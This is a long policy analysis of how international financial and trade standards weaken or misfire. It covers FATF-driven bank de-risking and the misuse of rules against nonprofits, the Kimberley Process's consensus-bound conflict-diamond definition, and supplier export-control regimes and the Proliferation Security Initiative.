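Suppose a large bank earns £20,000 a year from serving a small foreign bank, spends £2,000 on checks, and could be fined £1 billion because of one bad client. It should drop the small bank if it thinks the yearly chance of that fine is higher than about 1 in 55,000. Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely, so dropping the small bank is the safe choice. A bank in a rich market faces the same fine but may earn hundreds of times as much from each client.

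HSBC paid a large penalty in 2012, and in 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the American authorities almost $9 billion for breaching United States sanctions. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* blames such penalties for banks' withdrawal from whole countries, and reports that Standard Chartered gave thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates a month's notice that it would close their accounts.

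The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) quotes a respondent who said banks were supposed to take a risk-based approach, "but what we have is a fear based approach". Some large banks also worried about being the last to remain in a country, and a few left for that reason without assessing the country themselves.

### The decline in correspondent banking

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller banks. Three quarters of the large banks reported a decline in their correspondent banking relationships, as did about half of the authorities. The Caribbean seemed the worst affected region. In a survey by the World Bank's private-sector arm (IFC, 2017), 27 per cent of banks reported a decline, and 35 per cent did so in Sub-Saharan Africa.

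Payment messages give a better measure than surveys. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, used data from SWIFT, the network that carries most of these messages. It found that the number of active correspondents fell by 6 per cent from the start of 2011 to the end of 2016, with a fall of about 15 per cent for payments in dollars and euros (FSB 2017). The total fell by another 4.1 per cent in 2017 (FSB 2018) and 3.4 per cent in 2018 (FSB 2019).

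Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, report a fall of 20 per cent from 2011 to 2018. The FSB's figures compound to a fall of only about 13 per cent, so the two series can't be measuring exactly the same thing. Both show a decline, which continued to at least 2022 in the data that Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, presented to Asian central bankers.

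In the FSB's survey, the 15 largest economies lost 3 per cent of their correspondent banks, while the 55 economies with a GDP below $10 billion lost 29 per cent and were left with four on average. Few countries lost access completely. In the World Bank survey, 54 per cent of the smaller banks had found a replacement or made another arrangement, and 6 per cent had been unable to. Some of the replacements cost much more.

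### How much the standards explain

The FSB asked 43 large banks why they had closed accounts between June 2015 and June 2016. The table shows their answers alongside results from the World Bank's survey. In the last row, the World Bank figure covers only concern about money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks could give several reasons, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| Reason | Share of closures in which it played a part (FSB) | Large banks citing it (World Bank) | Smaller banks citing it (World Bank) |
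|---|---|---|---|
| Business strategy, including unused accounts | 40.7% | 30% | 35% |
| Lack of profit | 21.5% | 80% | 46% |
| Overall appetite for risk | 19.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Money laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions or reputation | 21.8% | 95% | 19% |

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. The World Bank asked whether a concern had played any part in a bank's decisions to drop clients, and nearly every large bank had dropped at least one partly over money laundering. The FSB asked about each closure, and money-laundering concerns figured in about a fifth of them. Smaller banks may also cite these concerns less often because the large bank did not, or legally could not, tell them the reason.

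The best available estimate is that a fifth of the closures had a compliance reason, but the share caused by FATF's standards could be higher or lower. It could be higher because the cost of checks also makes clients unprofitable, and because the sample left out American banks, whose regulators impose some of the heaviest fines. It could be lower because the estimate counts closures due to sanctions that FATF did not write. The estimate also includes closures that the standards are meant to produce, such as dropping a bank that breaks the rules.

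FATF concludes that profit is the main reason for the lost accounts and that rules against money laundering are a related factor. FATF has an interest in saying so, but the FSB's figures support the conclusion.

The standards matter much more in a few countries. Rice and von Peter estimate that repeated listing by FATF as high-risk added about 20 percentage points to a country's loss of correspondent banks, though they call their analysis preliminary. A short period of monitoring had little or no effect. In the FSB's survey, the 20 places that FATF was monitoring in 2011 lost 12 per cent of their correspondents, compared with a world average of 18 per cent. Iran and North Korea lost 79 per cent. This weakens the case that monitoring alone usually drives correspondents away.

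### Migrants' money and aid payments

Money-transfer firms, which handle most of the money that migrants send home, need bank accounts to settle payments between countries. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed 82 of these firms for the G20. Its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) found that 46 per cent had received notice that a bank would close their accounts, and 28 per cent no longer had access to banking services. Forty-five per cent said their agents, the local shops that take in or pay out the cash, had lost access.

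Most of the firms without a bank kept operating, some by transporting cash or using personal bank accounts. Those payments are harder for the police to trace than the ones they replaced, which defeats part of the purpose of the rules.

The banks and transfer firms cited low profits, pressure from correspondent banks and fear of regulators as reasons for the closures. Neither group put actual violations of money-laundering law among its top five reasons. Only two of the 13 governments that replied knew of a bank that the authorities had penalized over its dealings with a transfer firm. The banks' fears seem well out of proportion to the known penalties, although only 25 banks answered and the World Bank did not consider their answers statistically significant.

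It is less clear that migrants pay more to send money as a result. Sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5 per cent in early 2025, according to World Bank figures cited by Smets, and the cost has fallen over time. Rice and von Peter found little evidence that the loss of correspondent banks had raised costs, but sending money was more expensive in countries with few of them.

Charities have a similar problem, because a relief group in a war zone needs more checks than an ordinary customer and brings the bank little income. The Charity & Security Network (2017) reported that two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with financial services. The survey covered 305 organizations, according to American Banker's *Another victim of bank de-risking*.

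That headline figure covers anything from an unusual request for documents to the loss of an account. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* reports that 37 per cent had delayed transfers, 33 per cent paid higher fees, 10 per cent had been unable to open an account and 6 per cent had lost one. Delays can still do serious harm, for example when money for winter fuel arrives in spring. The survey does not cover local charities in places such as Yemen, which probably have more trouble than American ones.

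In a submission to FATF, nonprofits argued that they and others were turning to hand-carried cash and unlicensed money brokers, which raises the risk of terrorist financing (Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Submission for Phase II of the Unintended Consequences (UIC) Workstream*). The argument is sound, though nobody knows how much money has moved this way.

### Recommendation 8 and its uses

Banks decide for themselves whom to serve, but governments make the laws that restrict charities, and FATF asked governments to review those laws. Its October 2001 recommendation on nonprofits, later numbered 8, called them "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse (Hall 2017, *Together Project Roundtable on Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*). Countries were to ensure that terrorists could not misuse them. The text did not distinguish between small local groups and relief agencies working among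 armed groups.

FATF had some grounds for concern. In 2003 the head of the Benevolence International Foundation, an American charity, pleaded guilty to diverting donations to fighters in Bosnia and Chechnya. But a few such cases did not justify suspecting nonprofits in general.

In June 2016 FATF dropped the phrase and asked countries to apply "focused and proportionate measures" only to the nonprofits they had identified as vulnerable. Even so, FATF found in 2021 that some governments, which it did not name, still used "FATF compliance" to justify intrusive supervision, limits on funding or bank accounts, and the forced closure of organizations.

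Nigeria had put nonprofits in the same legal category as casinos and car dealers, businesses with duties to prevent money laundering. Nonprofits had to register with a special anti-money-laundering unit, and banks often demanded proof of registration before opening an account. FATF's standards do not put nonprofits in that category. Nigerian groups spent years pointing this out, and the money-laundering act of 2022 left nonprofits out.

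FATF put Nicaragua on its grey list in 2020. In 2022 the government passed a law that gave the interior ministry close control over nonprofits' registration and foreign donations, and presented it as a way to meet FATF's Recommendation 8. FATF took Nicaragua off the list that October, but voiced concern that the country might be misapplying FATF standards to suppress nonprofits. By late 2024 the government had closed more than 5,000 organizations, including 1,500 in one day that August.

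Nigeria's government seems to have misread FATF's rules, since it corrected its law after critics explained the mistake. Nicaragua's law looks like deliberate abuse. President Ortega's government had begun closing organizations that criticized it in 2018, before the grey-listing, so FATF did not cause the campaign, but it did give the government a respectable reason for it. FATF then removed Nicaragua from the list, so the government faced no penalty from FATF for the campaign.

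Some harm comes from the standards themselves, even when a government reads them correctly and means well. The rules in force in 2021 required extra checks where risk was high but only allowed simplified checks where it was low, so a cautious official had reason to add rules and little reason to remove them. FATF's assessors also did not consistently ask whether a country's measures disrupted legitimate charities. Most of their reports left out possible human rights abuses, even ones that credible sources had widely reported.

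A government could get a lower FATF rating for being too lax with charities, but seldom for being too harsh. FATF mostly blames the harm to charities on governments implementing its standards incorrectly. That is fair for Nicaragua, but less convincing where FATF's own assessments rewarded strictness. Broad national definitions of terrorism made the harm worse because they also broadened what counted as helping terrorists.

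### FATF's corrections

In February 2021 FATF began a study of unintended consequences, covering de-risking, financial exclusion, the undue targeting of nonprofits and the curtailment of human rights. In August WiredGov's *Good Intentions* complained that FATF had not published the findings. In October FATF released a summary, but not the full report. The summary was fairly frank about the faults in FATF's own evaluations, and it led to changes in the standards.

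In November 2023 FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 again. Countries must now identify which organizations meet FATF's definition of a nonprofit, assess their risks and avoid unduly disrupting legitimate work. FATF also changed what assessors check and published a paper with examples of good and bad practice, according to FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences*.

The results of the 2016 revision are a reason for caution about the latest one. Five years after it, FATF found that most countries had still not adequately assessed the risks in their nonprofit sector. In a UN questionnaire, fewer than half of the states that replied said their approach to nonprofits was risk-based and respected human rights. Participants at an October 2023 meeting in Bonn said that regional bodies also lag behind when FATF changes a standard (Global NPO Coalition on FATF, 2023). Assessors began applying the latest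 text only in the current round, so most countries have not yet been assessed against it.

The 2025 changes addressed the imbalance between extra and simplified checks. Recommendation 1 had said that countries "may decide to allow simplified measures" where risks were low. FATF (2025) revised it that February to say that countries should allow and encourage such measures. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF guidance on inclusion finalized*, guidance issued that June added that where two measures would work equally well, "the least burdensome option" would usually be the right one. Changing the rule is a better fix than giving banks more advice, because assessors can now hold governments to it. However, the change leaves the size of the fines as it was, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on account closures.

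In 2025, FATF also introduced a procedure for cases where misuse of its standards harms nonprofits. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, describes a similar process in *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF criticized FATF's version for not accepting submissions directly from civil society (*Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society*, 2025). That is a serious weakness, because the organizations a government has just closed are the most likely to know about the abuse.

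### The Security Council's humanitarian exemption

In resolution 2462 of 2019, the Council only urged states to consider how their counter-terrorism measures affect humanitarian work. The Charity & Security Network pointed out at the time that the resolution contained no provision on de-risking.

The Council took a stronger step on 9 December 2022, when it decided in resolution 2664 that paying for or supplying humanitarian aid does not breach a UN asset freeze if the aid comes from UN agencies, the Red Cross movement or certain other groups, such as nonprofits taking part in UN aid plans. An aid agency can therefore pay a port fee or a tax to an authority that a sanctioned person controls, though it must make reasonable efforts to limit the benefit to that person.

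Fourteen members voted in favour. India abstained, warning that terrorist groups in its region had posed as humanitarian organizations to escape sanctions. The Council partly addressed this concern by limiting the exemption to two years for the sanctions list covering al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In December 2024 it renewed the exemption for that list without an end date.

The exemption covers only freezes imposed by the Council and its committees. It does not cover the people and groups that governments choose to list under resolution 1373, or the sanctions of the United States and the European Union. The United States added similar exemptions to many of its own sanctions programmes eleven days after the vote, which probably mattered more to banks that deal in dollars.

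Most evidence of the exemption's effect on payments comes from aid groups' own reports. The exemption removes a legal reason for banks to refuse a transfer to Yemen or Syria, but a bank that earns a few dollars from the transfer may still refuse it.

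## The Kimberley Process and the weakening of a standard by consensus

The Security Council adopted the humanitarian exemption in 2022 even though India abstained. But in the Kimberley Process, the certificate scheme for rough diamonds, one government can block almost any decision. The scheme's American chair was already urging participants to keep pace with a changing world in 2012 (Milovanovic, *Kimberly Process*). When they met in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, they were still using the definition of a conflict diamond that they had adopted in 2002.

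Dilution is the loss of a standard's precision, scope or enforcement when more states have to join it or agree to it. It takes three forms:

- weakening at adoption, when negotiators soften a text to win over reluctant governments;
- freezing, when members cannot agree to change a text that no longer fits the problem;
- non-enforcement, when members take no action against a state that breaks the rule.

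A remedy for one form of weakening may do nothing for another. A stricter text, for example, is little use if nobody will enforce it.

### From embargoes to a certificate

In the 1990s rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with diamonds. The Security Council responded with binding embargoes on one country at a time. In 1998 it banned imports of Angolan diamonds without a government certificate of origin, and in July 2000 it imposed a similar rule on Sierra Leone. The Council later noted that the government was handling more of Sierra Leone's diamonds, according to UN News' *Security Council votes to continue ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone* (2002). But smugglers could carry the stones into Liberia and sell them as Liberian, so in 2001 the Council banned Liberia's diamonds too.

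Meanwhile campaigners, led by Global Witness in London, publicized how diamonds sold by rebels reached jewellers. Botswana, Namibia and South Africa had no such rebels but depended on the same customers, and companies such as De Beers feared a boycott. Southern African producers called a meeting in the South African town of Kimberley in May 2000. Trading states, the industry and campaign groups joined the talks that followed.

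On 1 December 2000 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 55/56 without a vote, the United Nations reported. The resolution called for a "simple and workable" international certification scheme for rough diamonds, based mainly on national schemes, so each government would run its own controls. In March 2002 the Assembly urged the negotiators to finish, and Botswana described success as a matter of life and death for southern Africa, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Urges Finalization of International Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (2002).

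Ministers launched the scheme at Interlaken in Switzerland on 5 November 2002, and it began on 1 January 2003. Four weeks later, at a two-minute meeting, the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1459 (2003)*, which "strongly supports" the scheme but creates no duty to join it. That April the General Assembly welcomed the scheme in resolution 57/302 and encouraged all UN members to take part, according to UN News' *General Assembly welcomes certification plan to stem trade in conflict diamonds*.

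The two 2003 resolutions endorsed a scheme that was already running, and 64 governments were participating by the end of January, according to ReliefWeb (2003). The 2000 resolution probably mattered more, because it gave the negotiators a mandate from every UN member before they had a text. None of the FATF standards had such a mandate.

The scheme also needed protection under trade law. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban one another's goods or treat some members worse than others. If the Security Council had ordered the ban, Article 103 of the Charter would have put the order above trade agreements. The Security Council had only supported the scheme, so eleven WTO members, including Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, asked for a waiver. The WTO's General Council granted it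 in May 2003, backdated it to 1 January and has since extended it.

The waiver left open whether the ban would have broken WTO rules. Its stated purpose was legal certainty. It also gave WTO members outside the scheme, whose trade the ban could hurt, a chance to object in a body where they had a vote.

### How the certificate works

Suppose a dealer in Angola sells rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. Under the scheme's founding document, published by the Kimberley Process (2017), Angola must have controls that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. Angolan officials issue a numbered certificate listing the stones' weight, dollar value, exporter and importer. The stones travel in a tamper-resistant container. Belgian officials check the certificate and confirm to Angola that the shipment arrived.

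The founding document mostly uses "should", and its legal force comes from national laws. These make the scheme binding in some 80 countries, according to *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013) by IMPACT, a Canadian campaign group.

Participants must also refuse to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme. In 2026 the scheme had 60 participants, representing 86 countries because the European Union counts as one participant. They produced 99.8 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN*. India cuts and polishes over 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, its commerce secretary said in Asianet Newsable's *India Strengthens Global Trade While Hosting Kimberley Process Event* (2026).

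A mining country outside the scheme therefore has almost no lawful buyers, and customs officers can refuse its shipments without any vote. Punishing a participant is much harder because the other participants must agree to suspend it. When they removed the Republic of the Congo in 2004, the country improved its controls and rejoined in 2007, so the threat of exclusion can work once participants agree to use it.

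The certificate has a weakness unrelated to voting. It covers a shipment, and it must list the country of origin only when all the stones come from the same country. After a trader in Dubai or Antwerp mixes parcels from several countries, the next certificate need not list any of them. IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) described a decline in the scheme's credibility, and IMPACT left the scheme that December.

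### A definition limited to rebels

The founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use "to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The Assembly's 2000 definition was slightly broader, because it covered rebels' military activities in general, including attempts to overthrow governments. Diamonds that paid for a rebel group's war against a rival militia would fit the Assembly's wording but perhaps not Kimberley's. The negotiators also added "allies", which could cover a government such as Liberia's that helped foreign rebels sell their stones.

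The definition of conflict diamonds was barely weakened when it was adopted, and it fit the wars that had prompted it. Campaigners conceded more on monitoring, where they had to accept voluntary review visits.

Any participant can propose a change to the document, but it needs the consensus of all participants. The industry and campaign groups, which have pushed hard for a wider definition, attend as observers and have no vote.

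The founding document's definition also refers to resolution 55/56 or "other similar UNGA resolutions which may be adopted in future". The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, without the consensus that the Kimberley Process requires. But the clause probably only helps to interpret the definition, and a new resolution could hardly delete the word "rebel" from it. The Assembly's diamond resolutions have also usually been based on a communiqué that the Kimberley Process had already agreed at its annual plenary meeting.

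### Marange and Global Witness's exit

In 2006 people found large diamond deposits at Marange in eastern Zimbabwe, and thousands came to dig. In late 2008 the army and police drove them out and killed more than 200 people, according to Human Rights Watch. Soldiers then ran digging syndicates of their own, and smugglers took stones to Mozambique, which was outside the Kimberley Process.

The killers worked for the government, so Marange's stones were not conflict diamonds under the definition. But Zimbabwe had failed to control its mines and exports, which broke the scheme's rules regardless of who dug the stones. A Kimberley team visited in mid-2009 and recommended a suspension. Several African governments opposed this at the November plenary, which instead agreed on a work plan and a monitor to approve exports from Marange.

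Consensus then worked against Zimbabwe for a time, because other participants could withhold approval of normal exports from Marange. In June 2011 the scheme's Congolese chair announced that exports could resume, but the United States, Canada and the European Union disputed this. The plenary approved exports that November on terms that campaigners thought far too weak. Global Witness, one of the groups most responsible for starting the scheme, left in December 2011, citing the decisions on Zimbabwe and the scheme's failures over Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela.

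The standard was weakened in two ways in the Marange case. The definition of conflict diamonds had not changed, so the scheme did not cover the killings. It did cover the smuggling, but member governments did not enforce the rules, and Zimbabwe avoided suspension. A wider definition alone would not have led to a suspension, because the same governments would still have had to agree to one.

### The Central African Republic

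The scheme acted much faster when a case fitted its definition of conflict diamonds. In March 2013 the Seleka, a coalition of rebel groups, overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. Participants suspended the country's diamond exports that May, and few had any reason to defend the rebels.

The suspension did not stop the trade. A UN panel estimated in 2014 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats out of the country since the suspension began. From 2015 participants allowed exports from areas they judged free of armed groups, and at the 2024 plenary in Dubai they lifted the rest of the embargo, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*.

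By then fighters from Wagner, a Russian mercenary group that had come to support the new government, were also in the trade with the government's approval. In 2023 the United States and the European Union sanctioned Diamville, a diamond trading company they linked to Wagner. Because Wagner was fighting for the government, Diamville's diamonds could fund violence against civilians without meeting the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds.

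### Russian diamonds after 2022

Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds, and the Russian state owns 33 per cent of Alrosa, the country's dominant producer, according to TRT World's *Kimberley process*. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine asked the Kimberley Process to examine whether diamonds were helping to pay for the war. The United States, Britain and others supported the request.

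Russia's diamonds are not conflict diamonds on the usual reading of the definition, because a national army is not a rebel movement. The definition also covers rebels' allies, and one could argue that this includes Russia, which had backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The plenary never decided that question. In 2023 Russia used the consensus rule to keep its own conduct off the record, refusing to accept a communiqué that acknowledged Ukraine's request. The plenary ended without an agreed communiqué for the first time.

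Russia's critics then adopted a separate rule that the wider scheme would not accept. The G7 countries and the European Union, a small group of rich buyers, banned Russian diamonds from January 2024 and extended the ban in stages to Russian stones polished in other countries. Russian rough diamonds could still enter India with valid Kimberley certificates.

The General Assembly has continued to adopt diamond resolutions. The April 2024 resolution passed by consensus, but a Russian official called it "largely technical" because the plenary had produced no communiqué to build on. In March 2025 the United States tried to remove four paragraphs that mentioned the UN's development goals. It lost 144 to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Commemorates Slave Trade Remembrance, Adopts Resolutions on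 Conflict Diamonds*.

The latest resolution also passed without a vote, on 15 April 2026. It had 50 co-sponsoring states, according to Jardim's *UAE KP chair updates UN General Assembly on 2025 achievements* (2026). In the debate, Britain regretted that the scheme had still not addressed Russia's diamond revenue. The European Union called the definition "very narrow" in *EU Statement* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Both still let the text pass. These unopposed adoptions show that governments want the scheme to survive, but they reveal little about whether governments agree on its purpose.

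### Repeated attempts to widen the definition

A three-year reform effort ended in New Delhi in 2019 without agreement, but participants endorsed stronger guarantees that the diamond companies had written for themselves. According to Engineering News' *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope*, sellers who use these guarantees commit to more than the scheme requires. The World Diamond Council, the industry's main body, said that a handful of large companies mined about 95 per cent of rough diamonds by value and that almost all of them already went further than the scheme. The guarantees partially substituted for a new definition of conflict diamonds, and they were least likely to reach the small diggers in places like Marange.

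Another attempt failed in Botswana in 2022. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which has 15 member countries, proposed wider wording, and the World Diamond Council said the proposal had broad support. Hopes were high before the November plenary in Dubai.

After five days the talks broke down over whether the definition should include state forces. According to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), Australia, Britain, Canada, Switzerland, Ukraine and the European Union wanted to include them, and the African producers did not. The producers argued that including them would politicize the scheme and undermine state sovereignty. Either side could have got a somewhat wider definition by accepting the other's version, but apparently neither preferred that to no agreement.

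The scheme's chair, from the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 participants had supported the change (Bin Sulayem, 2025, *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*). The World Diamond Council blamed a small number of participants for blocking it (Parker, 2025, *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*). The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition admitted that it sounded "like a broken record" (2025, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process*).

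In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the European Union also complained that it had been impossible to discuss Russia's diamonds. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reported that the plenary could not even choose a chair for 2026. Thailand, as vice-chair, would normally have taken over, but India eventually did.

India's plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's new president, told delegates, "We need a decision on two words", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The Indian commerce secretary set the more modest aims of an agreed communiqué and continuity for the scheme's small secretariat.

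### The case for consensus

Consensus has kept the main producers in the scheme. The members of the African association mine about 60 per cent of the world's rough diamonds, and Russia mines about a third. If those countries left together, the remaining participants would lose most of their supply unless they dropped the ban on trade with outsiders. They would probably drop it, and exclusion would no longer be a threat. In November 2026, India's ambassador to the UN argued more broadly that resource governance works best when it is "voluntary, consensus-based, and nationally led".

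Defenders also point to the small share of conflict diamonds in the market. In the late 1990s De Beers put the share at about 4 per cent of world production, and some critics put it as high as 15 per cent. Defenders now usually say it is below 1 per cent. Some call 99.8 per cent of diamonds conflict-free, but that is the share of world production that comes from participants, who can still certify a smuggled stone by mistake or for a bribe.

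The scheme explains only part of the fall. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the first Kimberley certificate was issued. Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to about $40 million in 2002, while the Council's earlier certificate rule was in force and peace was returning. They passed $140 million in 2005, and by then Kimberley was probably helping, because smugglers had fewer places to sell.

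The narrow definition of conflict diamonds also keeps the percentage low. Stones from Marange and Russia never counted, so the figure cannot show how much diamond money now pays for violence. It does support the smaller claim that few rebel groups now finance themselves with diamonds on the scale of the 1990s.

### Universality or the consensus rule

The scheme is open to every state that can meet its requirements, but more than half of UN members are still outside it, so it is more a very large club than a universal body. FATF also works by consensus and has revised its standards many times.

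| | Kimberley Process | FATF |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 60 participants, representing 86 countries | 38 countries and territories |
| Who can join | Any state able to apply the scheme | States that the members admit |
| Effect on outsiders | No trade in rough diamonds with participants | Evaluation and possible listing, without a vote |
| Main text | Definition unchanged since 2002 | Revised in 2003 and 2012, and in parts since |
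| Russia since 2022 | Full participant | Suspended in February 2023 |

Size explains some of the difference, since 38 governments can reach agreement more easily than 60. FATF's founders also had similar aims, and later members such as China, India and Russia had to accept the existing rules to join. Kimberley's producers, by contrast, took part from the first meeting, and a stricter rule would threaten a main source of income for some of them.

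The two organizations also use the word "consensus" differently. FATF grey-listed Pakistan in 2018 while Türkiye was reportedly still opposed, because one objection was not enough to block the decision. It could hardly have suspended Russia if it had needed Russia's agreement. According to Krawitz's *How to define conflict diamonds?*, changing the definition in the Kimberley Process requires unanimity.

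The consensus rule therefore weakened the standard more than broad membership did, though it would have done less harm if the members had wanted the same things. The Kimberley Process could not have been limited to countries with the same aims, because a trade ban that left out Russia, Angola and Zimbabwe would have missed many of the diamonds it was meant to control.

A "consensus minus one" rule, which removes the accused state's veto, would have helped in some cases. European governments used it to suspend Yugoslavia from their main security forum in 1992. Under that rule, Russia alone could not have kept Ukraine's request out of the 2023 communiqué, although its allies might have. Zimbabwe would still have escaped suspension in 2009, because its neighbours objected too.

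Majority voting would not have guaranteed a new definition in 2025. If Bin Sulayem's 30 supporters were the only ones, they made up half of the participants, short of a two-thirds majority. The producers could also have walked out after losing a vote.

FATF has run into similar limits as its membership has grown. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, but Russia was still not on the list after the October 2026 update.

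## Export-control and interdiction groups outside the United Nations

FATF and the Kimberley Process both obtained UN resolutions urging every state to follow their rules. The main groups that control exports of weapons technology have not, although the Security Council used some of their lists in its sanctions on North Korea. These groups still choose their own members, write their own lists and meet in private.

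### What the five groups agree on

Four of the five groups coordinate export licences to close gaps between national controls. The Australia Group, for example, began after UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons in its war with Iran. That August, Australia put export controls on eight chemicals that Iraq was seeking, and fourteen other countries imposed similar controls. Iraq's buyers then looked for gaps between the national lists. In June 1985 the fifteen governments met to align them, according to Australia's account in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022).

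The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western governments had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in 1993, when they also wanted to give Russia access to high technology, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Russia became a founding member.

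The fifth group, the Proliferation Security Initiative, tries to stop shipments that are already on their way.

| Group | Founded | Participants | What they agree on | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | Export conditions and lists for nuclear and dual-use goods | Consensus |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | Lists and guidelines for chemical and biological goods | Consensus |
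| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 countries | A missile list, and a ban on exporting factories for the largest missiles | Consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 countries | Lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and reports on some sales | Consensus |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | 111 endorsing states | Principles for intercepting weapons shipments | Each state decides whether to act |

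SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on peace and security, notes that the agreements in the other three supplier groups, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, are politically but not legally binding. No member of the Australia Group can veto another's sale.

Members of the Australia Group are supposed to notify each other when they refuse an export licence. In 2002 the group adopted guidelines that include a "no undercut" pledge, under which members should consult a member that has refused a sale before approving it themselves. The guidelines also contain a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

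### Why the suppliers stayed outside the UN

Suppliers keep these arrangements out of the UN mainly because the lists are too detailed, the notices of refused sales are secret, the groups want to choose their members, and a UN body might block or rewrite the rules.

The lists are full of technical thresholds, and diplomats in the General Assembly are badly placed to argue about details such as the alloy in a valve. Other universal bodies do manage technical lists, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, includes lists of chemicals. In November 2019, about a year after the first proposals, the parties added the type of nerve agent used in an attack in Salisbury, England. A universal body can therefore revise a technical list fairly quickly when its members want to, but this was the first change to the convention's lists in the 22 years since it took effect.

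Secrecy is a better reason to limit membership. When a country refuses an export licence and notifies other governments, the notice reveals which buyer it distrusts. If every state received these notices, some would reach the buyer's own government, and the buyer could try again under another name. Australia argued in 2022 that governments would share less information if every state received it, and that licensing officers who knew less would refuse more sales as a precaution.

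This justifies keeping the notices confidential, but not excluding outsiders from writing the lists, which the groups publish anyway. Members have not always taken the notices seriously. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 American audit that found 65 per cent of the missile group's members were not reporting refusals on time.

These groups choose their members, which keeps out governments that want the goods for weapons. A country applying to the Australia Group must belong to both the chemical and biological weapons conventions and control every item on the group's lists. All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group must agree before it invites a new state, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

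But the same rule lets one government keep a country out for its own reasons. Italy held up India's entry to the missile group in 2015, reportedly over the arrest of two Italian marines. India has also tried for years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members again failed to agree on India's application in 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024). China has led the opposition, pointing out that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This case is harder to judge than the marines dispute, because China's objection concerns nuclear weapons, but China is also India's rival.

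Suppliers also worry that importing states could outvote them in the General Assembly, which has some basis because importers are the majority there. Their other worry, that a permanent member could veto an update in the Security Council, is a poor reason for staying outside the United Nations, because any of the 48 participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group can already block a decision there, while only five governments have a veto in the Council.

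### Interdiction at sea and the 1540 draft

On the high seas, a warship normally may not stop a foreign merchant ship without the consent of the state where the ship is registered, known as the flag state. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, and found Scud missiles hidden under sacks of cement. The missiles were for Yemen, which was free to buy them, so the United States let the ship continue.

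President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on 31 May 2003, and that September the United States and ten other countries published its principles. Participants promise not to take part in weapons trade with states or groups of "proliferation concern", to search their own ships when they have good reason for suspicion, and to consider letting other participants search them. The Bush administration later credited the Initiative with stopping the ship BBC China, though a former State Department official disputed that.

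In the same month, Bush asked the Security Council for what became Resolution 1540. The sponsors' draft called on states to interdict illicit shipments, which would have given the Council's support to the Initiative's main activity. China objected because it doubted that the Initiative was lawful. Other governments could also have read the clause as permission to board ships without the flag state's consent. In March 2004, the sponsors removed the reference to interdiction.

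Paragraph 10 of the adopted resolution only "calls upon" states to take "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", as far as their own laws and international law allow. American officials could still cite the paragraph in support of the Initiative, but it created no new right to search ships.

The Initiative could manage without the clause because participants use powers they already have, mostly in their own ports and waters and over their own ships. It creates no new legal framework and has no secretariat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. Participants can decline any operation. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify, and would probably have caused a dispute over the rights of flag states.

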